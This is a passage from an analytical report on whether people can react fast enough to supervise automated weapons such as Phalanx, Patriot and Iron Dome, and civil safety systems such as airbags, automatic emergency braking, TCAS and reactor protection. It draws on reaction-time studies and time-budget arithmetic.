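The experiment could underestimate or overestimate the time real drivers need. The participants were alert young people at an engineering university, they knew what the test would ask, and no car changed lane or braked. Tired drivers in real traffic would probably need longer. But a driver doesn't need to remember every car, and can often ignore the ones behind. The test mostly measured perception, and it measured projection only indirectly, through speed judgements. It did not test comprehension, which matters most in deciding whether to fire a weapon.

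A different kind of test gives a similar range. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who steered throughout with drivers who took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a place where a hazard might be hidden. Lu and colleagues reported that the drivers who took over needed at least eight seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian as reliably as those who had steered throughout. In a later article, Lu, Happee and de Winter estimated that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness. Regaining full control can take longer, and other simulator studies suggest that a driver's steering may take 20 to 40 seconds to settle.

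These times apply to someone who starts with almost no knowledge of the scene. An operator who has followed events from the beginning already knows most of it and only has to interpret what changes, so they can make a sound decision in far less time. This is why continuous attention matters so much when supervising a fast machine.

### Leaving the pilot in charge of weapon release

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested what happens when a machine finds the target and a person decides whether to fire. Twelve pilots, with an average of 1,183 flying hours, flew a single-seat simulator. They had to follow a path through the sky, press a key whenever one of five lights or four gauges went wrong, and attack targets on the ground. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, and each shape required a different weapon.

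The pilots always did the flying and the monitoring themselves. The attack task had three versions:

- Manual: the pilot found the target, identified it, chose the weapon and fired.
- Partial automation: the computer found and identified the target and selected the weapon, and the pilot decided whether to release it.
- Full automation: the computer did everything, and the pilot only watched and later reported how many targets it had correctly destroyed.

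Each pilot flew three four-minute manual trials and two six-minute automated trials, one with partial automation and one with full automation. About one target appeared per minute. In both automated trials, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target, so the pilots had a reason to check its work.

Hancock reports that the pilots followed the flight path most accurately with full automation, less accurately with partial automation and least accurately with none. The size of this benefit is unclear because the average errors given in the text, 1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated ones, contradict the stated result.

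The monitoring task reversed the ranking of the two kinds of automation. Pilots took an average of 3.28 seconds to respond to a faulty light or gauge with partial automation and 3.81 seconds with full automation, though neither result differed significantly from the manual trials. Hancock suggests that pilots who could not stop the computer from firing kept watching it, so they looked at the lights and gauges less often, while those with partial automation could relax between targets because nothing would happen without their consent.

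Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release, but the experiment only weakly supports this. A gain of about half a second on a side task came with less accurate flying, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other. The experiment also could not compare the quality of firing decisions, because the pilots made none in full automation. The targets were simple shapes, such as pyramids, that experienced pilots almost never confused, and the pilots did not have to judge whether a target was a civilian.

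The pilots in the monitoring task needed more than three seconds to press a key, compared with 0.2 seconds for someone waiting for a single light, because they were also flying and dealing with targets. Estimates of how quickly a weapon's operator could intervene should therefore allow for the operator's other tasks.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

People become worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Hancock cites earlier research showing that full automation can create this kind of work, because someone still has to monitor the task.

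Hancock's own pilots noticed all but one of the computer's wrong weapon choices. But they watched for only six minutes at a time, a target appeared about every minute, and they knew they would have to answer a question at the end. He warned that real targets are much rarer and that his trials were probably too short for vigilance to suffer. An air-defence crew, such as one operating Patriot missiles, may wait through many uneventful hours and then have seconds to decide.

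An operator who is paying attention may still trust the machine too much. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, although her article is a commentary with no measurements of her own. Accepting a machine's decision is a bias only if checking it would have led to a better one, and Kahn also gives an example where trust is correct. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the F/A-18's flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can.

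The drift-diffusion model can show how automation bias and time pressure might combine. Suppose the machine gives its answer first, and the operator starts halfway towards accepting it. With v and s at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the operator starts at 0.75 on the machine's side. If the machine is right, the operator agrees with it 99 per cent of the time and takes 0.72 seconds on average instead of 1.36. If the machine is wrong, the operator accepts its mistake 22 per cent of the time instead of 5.

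That head start is reasonable for a machine that is right about 82 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy stays at 95 per cent and the average decision is faster. But about 85 per cent of the operator's errors now occur when the machine is wrong, and those are the cases the operator is there to catch.

A deadline makes this much worse. Suppose the operator has to hurry and lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 1, but trusts the machine as much as before. The head start of 0.75 is now three-quarters of the evidence needed to accept the machine's answer. At this threshold, the operator accepts 60 per cent of the machine's mistakes, compared with 12 per cent without the head start. These figures follow from the chosen values, and real operators may rely on a machine more or less. But an operator who must approve every shot, and therefore counts as in the loop, could still accept most of the machine's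 mistakes under enough time pressure.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to calculate how much of an outcome depends on the person and how much on the machine. The person's share was often low, even when the person had major functions to perform. The model does not account for time, so it cannot be used to calculate how much smaller the share becomes when the person has only a second or two to decide.

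## Which threats leave less time than a person needs?

Few threats arrive in less than half a second. Grenades and missiles fired at a vehicle from close range do, but missiles aimed at ships, bases and cities usually take several seconds to several minutes to arrive after a radar detects them.

### Calculating the time budget

Suppose a radar detects a threat at range R, and the threat closes at speed v. It arrives after R/v seconds, but the defenders cannot spend all of that time deciding. The radar needs several readings to form a track, which is a reliable estimate of the threat's path. The weapon then has to aim, and its interceptor, flying at speed u, has to meet the threat at a safe distance d from whatever the defenders are protecting. That gives

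time budget = R/v − tracking time − aiming time − d/u − d/v

The interceptor takes d/u seconds to reach the meeting point, and the threat would take another d/v seconds to fly from there to its target. Both intervals reduce the time available for a decision. If the time left is negative, even an instant decision comes too late. The formula slightly understates the time people have, because they can start assessing a threat while the radar is still tracking it.

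The examples that follow use round numbers for illustration. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres at 300 metres per second arrives in 0.33 seconds. A person who reacts in 0.2 seconds would leave 0.13 seconds for tracking, aiming and interception, and only if they were already watching the launcher with a finger on the button. A grenade fired from 150 metres at the same speed would arrive in half a second.

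A missile that skims the sea takes much longer to arrive, although the curve of the Earth hides it at first. From a height h, the horizon is about √(2rh) away, where r is the Earth's radius. Radar waves bend slightly downwards, so engineers use a radius a third larger than the real one, which puts the horizon at about 4.12√h kilometres for h in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water has a horizon of 18.4 km, and a missile 5 metres above the water becomes visible 9.2 km beyond that, at about 28 km. From there it arrives in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 31 seconds at 900.

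Suppose that tracking takes 5 seconds and aiming 3, and that an interceptor flying at 900 metres per second must meet the missile 3 km out. The time budget is then 71 seconds for the slower missile and 16 for the faster one. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the budget by more than three-quarters because tracking and aiming still take the same time.

The radar's position matters as much as the missile's speed. A radar aircraft 5,000 metres above the ship would have a line of sight to the same missile from about 300 km, which is more than five minutes away at the higher speed. Its radar would still have to pick out such a small target against the waves. The crew's warning time therefore depends partly on the equipment its navy has.

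### How people and machines divide the work

Automatic defences are common. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defences that can select and attack targets while a person supervises. They sometimes write that these countries use such systems and sometimes that they "employ or have in development" at least one, so some of the 30 may not have had a working system at the time. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries. The counts probably differ because SIPRI included semi-automatic systems, while Scharre and Horowitz worked from selected examples of supervised autonomous ones.

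In six well-known systems, the work divides roughly like this:

| System | What the machine decides | What people decide beforehand | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy, on Israeli armoured vehicles | Whether a projectile is a threat, and when to fire | Whether to switch it on | The crew can shut it down, but not in time to prevent a particular shot |
| Phalanx, a gun on warships | Which objects to attack, in what order, and when to stop firing | The mode, and the range of speeds that counts as a threat | An operator can override it |
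| Centurion, the land version of Phalanx | The same, for rockets, shells and mortar rounds | Where to place it, and which airspace it can safely fire into | An operator, who can use cameras to confirm the threat |
| Iron Dome, against rockets and shells | Where a rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting | Which places to protect, and the mode | An operator, who approves each launch in manual mode |
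| Patriot, against aircraft and missiles | What an object is and, in automatic mode, whether to fire | The mode and the rules of engagement | An operator, who can also abort a missile in flight |
| Aegis, on warships | Which threats come first and, in automatic mode, when to fire | The conditions for attack, and when to use automatic mode | The crew, if it is quick enough |

Published operating modes are only a rough guide to what crews do. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes 28 systems. Its sources include press releases, marketing material and news reports, which Watts and Bode found vague and sometimes contradictory. They also had little information about the rules that crews follow. For Iron Dome, they cite both the US Defense Department, which describes a person in the loop, and analysts who call the system fully autonomous.

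### When even a reflex is too slow

Active protection systems such as Trophy are the clearest case for automation. SIPRI found 17 designs that physically destroy or deflect incoming projectiles, and all 17 detect, track and attack them without human approval. A person does not have time to authorise a shot or even to supervise it.

According to a report cited by SIPRI, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. These distances must allow for more than reaction time, since a missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 1.3 seconds to cover 400 metres. A good human reaction time is 300 milliseconds when there is more than one possible response, so a system that waited for a crew member would leave the vehicle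 exposed to missiles launched from closer than 400 metres.

The same missile fired from 2 km away would take nearly seven seconds to arrive, long enough for an alert crew member to press a button. Designers cannot know how close the shooter will be, so they have to build for the shortest range.

People still make choices that affect the outcome. Russia's Drozd, the first such system in service, covered only the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret towards the side they wanted to protect. Many systems use explosive rounds that could kill nearby soldiers or civilians, so the crew's most serious decision is whether to switch the system on. SIPRI repeats a report that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014, but adds that armies had rarely used these systems in combat. Published details suggest that Trophy shuts down on an unmanned vehicle if the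 vehicle loses contact with its operator.

### When there is time to react but not to judge

Phalanx is the last defence of many warships. According to Watts and Bode, its search radar picks up a missile at 10 miles, its fire-control radar locks on at 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles. These distances imply the following times:

| Speed of the missile | From detection to opening fire | From lock to opening fire | From opening fire to impact |
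|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 43 s | 16 s | 11 s |
| 900 m/s | 14 s | 5 s | 4 s |

An operator could react within any of these intervals, so the half-second limit cannot be the reason for Phalanx's automatic mode. Crews use that mode when they would not have time to deliberate. The five seconds after lock are fewer than the roughly seven that distracted drivers need to regain awareness of the road, and an officer has more to work out than a driver.

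The Phalanx software checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed falls within set limits. Over open sea, an object flying towards a warship at 900 metres per second just above the waves is almost certainly a missile, and an officer with ten more seconds would have little to add. Slower objects are harder to identify, but they leave more time. A later version of Phalanx has control stations where operators can look at helicopters and fast boats before firing, and early models of that version needed a person to point the gun at small boats.

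The three tests have a serious gap. SIPRI notes that close-in guns seldom carry equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, so a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship could pass all three. Somebody has to prevent this by other means, such as keeping aircraft away or switching the gun to manual. Sources differ on how closely people supervise these guns. SIPRI assumes that a person normally supervises them and can abort the attack, while Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a UK parliamentary committee, reports that Phalanx on British ships can engage missiles in automatic mode "without immediate human supervision".

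On land, the sky is busier than at sea and stray rounds fall on people. The US Army has used Centurion in Iraq since 2005 to protect sites such as Baghdad's Green Zone from rockets and mortars. Mortar rounds can take a long time to arrive. Ignoring air resistance, a round fired at 150 metres per second and an angle of 70 degrees lands 1.5 km away after about 29 seconds. Because its arc is predictable, a radar can work out where it will land long before it does. The remaining danger is hitting an aircraft. Air-defence crews reduce it by entering the flight paths of civilian and friendly planes beforehand, so the software can determine where it is safe to fire.

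Missile launchers with similar ranges themselves take several seconds to respond. Watts and Bode list response times of 4 to 6 seconds for Russia's Pantsir, 5 to 8 for its Tor and 6 for both the French Crotale and the British Rapier. An operator who took half a second to press a button would lengthen a six-second response by about 8 per cent, while one who took seven seconds to make a judgement would more than double it.

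In Rapier's optical mode, the operator finds the target and holds it in the sights with a joystick while the missile flies. The Crotale operator has only a time-limited veto, yet the two systems have the same published response time. This makes it hard to argue that half a second of human reaction time forces an army to automate this kind of weapon. The figures do not prove that the operator adds no delay, because they may measure different intervals and Rapier's may describe its radar-guided mode.

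Iron Dome gives its crews about as little time as any system that requires their approval. General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said in 2018 that a crew had five seconds to decide whether to intercept what turned out to be machine-gun fire. The software predicts within a fraction of a second whether a rocket will hit a populated area or open ground. In five seconds, an operator cannot repeat that calculation, and can do little more than accept the result or look for an obvious reason to refuse. Much of the decision was already settled by the rule Haimovich described, that anything launched from the ground towards Israeli territory counts as a threat.

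### Patriot's two modes

Patriot crews have less time to respond to ballistic missiles than to aircraft. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes 400 seconds to cover 100 km, while a ballistic missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second takes about 67 seconds. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

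In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains why the second mode exists. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Early studies found its software too "brittle" for that setting, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and crews were first instructed not to use automatic mode.

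Upgrades from 1988 onwards let Patriot attack ballistic missiles, which required more automation. Hawley calls the details of such an engagement "too complex and time-limited" for direct human participation. This is convincing for details such as calculating where two very fast objects will meet, but it doesn't show that nobody could approve the launch. Early reports on Israel's Arrow, which also intercepts ballistic missiles, described officers deciding when to fire. Patriot's designers could have kept more points at which people could intervene, and Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing.

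Being able to abort a missile in flight gives Patriot's operators extra time to correct a mistake. In the formula, the interceptor's flight time, d/u, reduces the time available to decide to fire, but not the time available to decide to abort. An interceptor that flies for 15 seconds gives its crew up to 15 more seconds to recognise an airliner. Gun crews can't abort a round in flight. The Dutch Goalkeeper, another ship's gun, fires 4,200 rounds a minute, so it fires about 35 more rounds if a supervisor takes half a second to press stop. Scharre and Horowitz say that operators of supervised defences in general may be too late to prevent the first wrong attack, but can stop the system before it makes more.

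### When numbers overwhelm the crew

A crew that can easily judge one missile may fail against ten. If each decision takes t seconds and the missiles appear together, one operator can deal with

number of threats = time budget / t

An operator who takes seven seconds per decision can judge ten missiles within the 71-second budget from the ship example, and two within the 16-second budget. Attackers try to send more missiles than the operator can judge, a tactic called saturation.

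A steady stream of missiles can saturate an operator too. If fast missiles appear every five seconds and each decision still takes seven, the operator falls two seconds further behind with every missile. The operator decides on the first five within the 16-second budget, with one second to spare on the fifth, but is one second late on the sixth.

Aegis, the combat system on many American and allied warships, can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once. The US Navy reserves its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, the threat most likely to be both fast and numerous. According to an article on The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, Aegis crews prepare for this mode by setting the conditions for attack before they deploy, with different settings for the crowded Persian Gulf than for the open Pacific. They watch the system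 while it runs, but they know they may not be able to interrupt it in time, so they put most of their effort into getting the settings right.

Automation removes the backlog of threats awaiting an operator's decision, but a weapon can still engage only a limited number at a time. Patriot can reportedly track 100 targets but guide only nine missiles at once. Phalanx can process six threats but has only one gun. If two missiles arrive together at 900 metres per second, the gun has less than four seconds to destroy both.

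Crews can also approve targets in groups. A single order to shoot down everything approaching from the north takes no longer for twenty missiles than for two. This saves time only if the group contains nothing the crew would want to spare, so it works better in empty airspace than near an airport.

### Hypersonic missiles

A defence that first detected a hypersonic missile 850 metres away could not stop it, with or without an operator. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and people often describe them as too fast for human decisions. At 1,700 metres per second, one would cover the 850 metres in half a second.

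Many hypersonic missiles fly high for most of their route, where the air is thin, so radar can detect them from much further away than a missile at wave height. A missile at an altitude of 20 km would come over the horizon of a ship's radar about 600 km away. Even if the radar detected it only at 200 km, the missile would take nearly two minutes to arrive, almost four times as long as the sea-skimming missile travelling at 900 metres per second.

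The deductions are larger, however. Suppose that an interceptor flying at 1,500 metres per second has to meet the missile 20 km out, and that tracking and aiming again take 8 seconds. The time budget is about 84 seconds, which is ample for one decision. If the missile's manoeuvres or poor radar coverage delay detection until 50 km, the budget falls below zero and an automatic system would miss it too. With these numbers and a seven-second decision, a machine would succeed where a deliberating person would not if detection came between about 56 and 68 km. Hypersonic speed can therefore justify automation in some circumstances, but automation does not help when detection comes too late.

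### Drone swarms

Most drones are slow. One flying at 50 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 5 km, so an operator who needed seven seconds to judge each one could judge 14 before the first arrived, ignoring the time needed to shoot them down. A swarm of 100 would need about seven operators working in parallel without interfering with each other. The case for automation against a swarm therefore rests on the number of drones and has little to do with reaction time. Reaction time does matter for a small drone that nobody notices until it is 25 metres away, because it would arrive in half a second.

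Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reported in August 2025 that Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the Pentagon's joint missile-defence command, expects enemy drone swarms to become large enough to overwhelm current defences. He wants systems that can identify a drone and choose a weapon against it accurately enough to work without a person. But identification is the hard part, and a faster machine does not identify drones more accurately. American forces also depend heavily on expensive missiles to shoot drones down, and automatic firing would not make the missiles cheaper or more plentiful.

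Defense One reports that Gainey put more weight on adding sensors, intelligence and people than on autonomy. Detecting the drones at 10 km instead of 5 would let each operator judge 28 of them instead of 14, which supports his emphasis on sensors.

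## How do civil safety systems act when people are too slow?

Civil engineers also have to deal with emergencies that develop faster than people can respond. Some of their systems act alone, some wait for a person to act first, and some only give advice. The systems at the top of this table leave the least to people:

| System | What triggers it | How long people have to act | Who can override it |
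|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | Deceleration that matches a serious crash | No time | Nobody |
| Protective relay on a power line | Current and voltage that suggest a short circuit | No time | Operators can reconnect the line later |
| Flight computer in an unstable aircraft | Nothing, because it works continuously | No time | Nobody |
| Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16 | A predicted path that meets the ground | Until about 1.5 seconds before the last chance to recover | The pilot |
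| Automatic emergency braking | An imminent collision with a vehicle or pedestrian | About a second after a warning | In most cars, a driver who steers or accelerates hard |
| Airborne collision avoidance (TCAS) | Another aircraft on course to come too close | 5 seconds | The pilot, who flies the manoeuvre |
| Nuclear reactor protection | Measurements outside set limits | No time for the shutdown, often 30 minutes for later steps | Operators, for some later steps |

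### Systems that act alone

An airbag has to fill before the driver's head reaches the steering wheel. Sensors measure how sharply the car is slowing down, and a computer fires the bag if the pattern matches a serious crash. The bag then fills in about 0.05 seconds, a quarter of the time a person needs to press a key when a light comes on.

Nobody can veto an airbag during a crash, so engineers had to decide in advance when it should stay off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, estimates that front airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. It also attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Many of the victims were children or people without seat belts, who were too close to the bag when it inflated. Manufacturers then made the bags inflate less forcefully and added seat sensors that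 switch off the passenger's bag for a small child.

Protective relays do a similar job for the electricity grid. A relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and triggers a breaker to disconnect the line if there seems to be a short circuit. This has to happen quickly, usually in about a tenth of a second, because the current could soon destroy equipment. An unnecessary disconnection usually does little harm because many breakers automatically reconnect the line soon afterwards. They do so because most short circuits on overhead lines are brief, often caused by lightning, and they disconnect the line again only if the fault remains.

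On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded line that had no short circuit, because the line's high current and low voltage matched the pattern of a distant fault. The power shifted to other lines, which more relays then disconnected, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost their electricity. Disconnecting one line does little harm when the rest of the grid has spare capacity, but it can cause widespread outages without that capacity.

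Flight computers steady aircraft whose errors grow faster than a pilot could correct them. The computers on the X-29, an experimental jet that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1984, issued up to 40 corrections a second. The pilot used the stick to request a manoeuvre, and the computers worked out how to move the control surfaces. An override would have been useless because the aircraft could not fly without the computers, so engineers installed three digital computers and three analogue backups.

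A flight computer does not remove the pilot's delay. Two Swedish Gripen fighters crashed, in 1989 and 1993, after the pilot and the flight-control system got out of step. In the 1993 crash, the pilot moved the stick so far and so fast that the control surfaces could not keep up. This lag delayed his corrections, and the aircraft began to swing, as the crossover model predicts. Saab, the manufacturer, changed the software.

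### Waiting until a pilot would have acted

The US Air Force introduced the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014 to protect pilots who are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. A computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started an emergency recovery now, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch the ground, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

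Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened early would interfere with their work, and they would probably switch it off. Flight tests suggested that pilots don't regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it begins within about 1.5 seconds of the last chance to avoid the ground. An attentive pilot would already have pulled up by then, so failing to do so is good evidence that something is wrong with the pilot. The pilot can still cancel the recovery.

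In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. The evidence is unusually clear because the flight recorder shows whether the pilot was doing anything when the computer took over.

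### Braking for the driver

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision. In its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA describes a system that warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not, and adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

How long can the car wait? At speed v, with a constant deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. It would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds without braking, so to avoid a stationary vehicle it must brake at least

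v / (2a)

seconds before the predicted impact. With hard braking on a dry road, at 8.8 metres per second squared, this is 0.8 seconds at 50 km/h, 1.3 seconds at 80 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 100 km/h.

A driver can often still avoid a crash by swerving when it is too late to brake. Moving two metres sideways takes roughly 0.8 seconds at any speed, if the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 6.9 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the last chances to brake and to swerve come at about the same time. At 100 km/h, the computer has to brake about 0.8 seconds before the driver loses the chance to swerve, so it may brake for a driver who was about to change lanes. The computer cannot wait until every attentive person would have acted, as Auto GCAS can at its best.

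NHTSA's test procedure suggests how quickly the agency expects drivers to react. The test driver releases the accelerator at the warning, or 2.1 seconds before the predicted impact if no warning has come by then. In some tests, the driver then brakes 1.1 seconds before impact. That leaves at least a second between releasing the accelerator and braking, which is longer than drivers typically need when they expect to brake but shorter than they need when surprised. At 80 km/h, a driver who began braking 1.1 seconds before reaching a stationary car would still hit it at about 28 km/h, even with the hard braking assumed above.

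The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, estimates that automatic braking halves the number of rear-end crashes and reduces crashes with pedestrians by 25 to 27 per cent. Braking for pedestrians is more difficult at night, when 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths occur.

False activations are the main drawback, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. NHTSA's rule includes two tests for this. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two stationary cars in the neighbouring lanes. The system fails if it adds more than 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) to any braking by the driver. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, wanted a limit of zero. NHTSA replied that very light automatic braking is hard to measure and unlikely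 to cause a crash.

Carmakers objected that two tests were a poor measure of performance on real roads, and one trade group pointed out that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any given test. NHTSA agreed that the tests were not comprehensive, but kept them as a minimum. It decided against requiring cars to record their automatic braking, although US accident investigators had warned that without such data they would struggle to determine what a system did in a crash.

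Automatic emergency braking in lorries can be dangerous when it activates falsely. *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026), an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, describes NHTSA's investigation of certain Freightliner lorries, which began in 2023 and is still open. Drivers had made 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead, and some of the lorries stopped completely in a traffic lane. Other truckers have blamed shadows from bridges and guardrails on bends.

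### The current status of the US braking rule

The US rule remains in force, but carmakers do not have to comply until 1 September 2029, and NHTSA wants to give them longer. On 24 November 2026 it published *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is only a proposal. It would move the deadline for large manufacturers to 1 September 2031 and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

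Almost all new cars have some form of automatic braking because 20 manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit it. But that promise covered only low speeds, and most deaths and injuries occur above 25 mph (40 km/h). The federal rule, FMVSS 127, is much stricter. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), an article in the National Law Review, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in the dark. They must also brake automatically for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, but they don't have to prevent every collision at those speeds.

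NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It also said that the technology was mature enough for a mandate, and that many cars from 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided collisions in tests. NHTSA now says progress has been slower than expected. In its preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

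The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, sued to block the rule in January 2025, and the case is still pending. In a Reuters report carried by the French site Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* (2026), the group argues that the 62 mph requirement is unrealistic and would make cars brake erratically. The group has an obvious interest in avoiding the cost, but the arithmetic of braking and swerving partly supports its complaint. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which finds it odd that the government is delaying this technology while speeding up approval of driverless cars that depend on it.

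### Telling the pilot what to do

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which leaves the final action to the pilots. It exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will come closest. If another aircraft is on course to come too close, TCAS first alerts the pilots. Then, 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, it issues an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to give instructions in opposite directions.

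TCAS bases its instructions on the pilot starting to respond within 5 seconds. If it later strengthens or reverses an instruction, it allows 2.5 seconds, because the pilot should already be prepared. Suppose TCAS tells the crew of an aircraft in level flight to climb at the usual 1,500 feet per minute, 25 seconds before the closest approach to another aircraft. A pilot who responds in 5 seconds, pulling up at the expected quarter of a g, will have climbed about 140 metres by then. One who takes 10 seconds will have climbed about 100 metres. A slow response is still useful, which is one reason TCAS can rely on a person.

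Pilots often don't respond to TCAS alerts the way the system assumes. In a 2007 analysis of radar recordings from the Boston area, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found that only 13 per cent of pilots told to climb responded as quickly and as strongly as TCAS assumed. Another 63 per cent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent moved in the wrong direction. Some of these pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they had enough room.

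The worst failure came from conflicting instructions. In 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend, and moments later their collision avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb. They followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their own TCAS and also descended. The collision killed 71 people. International rules now state clearly that pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly TCAS manoeuvres automatically.

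### Giving nuclear operators half an hour

Nuclear plants automate the safety actions that must happen within seconds and leave some slower ones to operators. If measurements such as pressure, temperature or power go outside set limits, the protection system drops control rods into the reactor, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. No operator has to approve this. The fuel still produces heat afterward, so operators may later have to adjust pumps or valves to keep it cool.

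Designers of nuclear plants may not assume that operators will respond to an accident immediately. British and German practice, for example, is to design plants so that nobody has to take a safety action for about 30 minutes after an accident begins. The United States has allowed shorter times for some actions, depending on the accident and the number of steps. The AP1000, a newer American design, needs no operator action for 72 hours, because gravity and natural circulation move the cooling water.

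An unnecessary shutdown costs a plant money, so many reactors have four separate sensors for each measurement and shut down only if at least two of them exceed the limit. Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of giving a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance that at least two do so together is

6(0.01)²(0.99)² + 4(0.01)³(0.99) + (0.01)⁴ ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700. A real emergency would go unnoticed only if three of the four failed to detect it. If each had a 1 per cent chance of missing it, that would happen about once in 250,000 emergencies. These odds depend on the sensors failing independently, so a shared fault, such as a calibration error in all four, could make them far worse.

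The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows why operators still matter after a reactor shuts down. The reactor shut down within seconds of the first fault and emergency cooling started about two minutes later, both automatically. But a valve had stuck open and was letting water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. They took more than two hours to isolate the leak. They had plenty of time to react, but even after half an hour they did not understand what was happening.

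### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and correct it immediately.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to raise the nose when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, and a high reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed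 high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counter it with the normal controls
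- doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength
- they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls
- they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised

These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. They led Boeing to classify unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the safety requirements were for the equipment, procedures and training.

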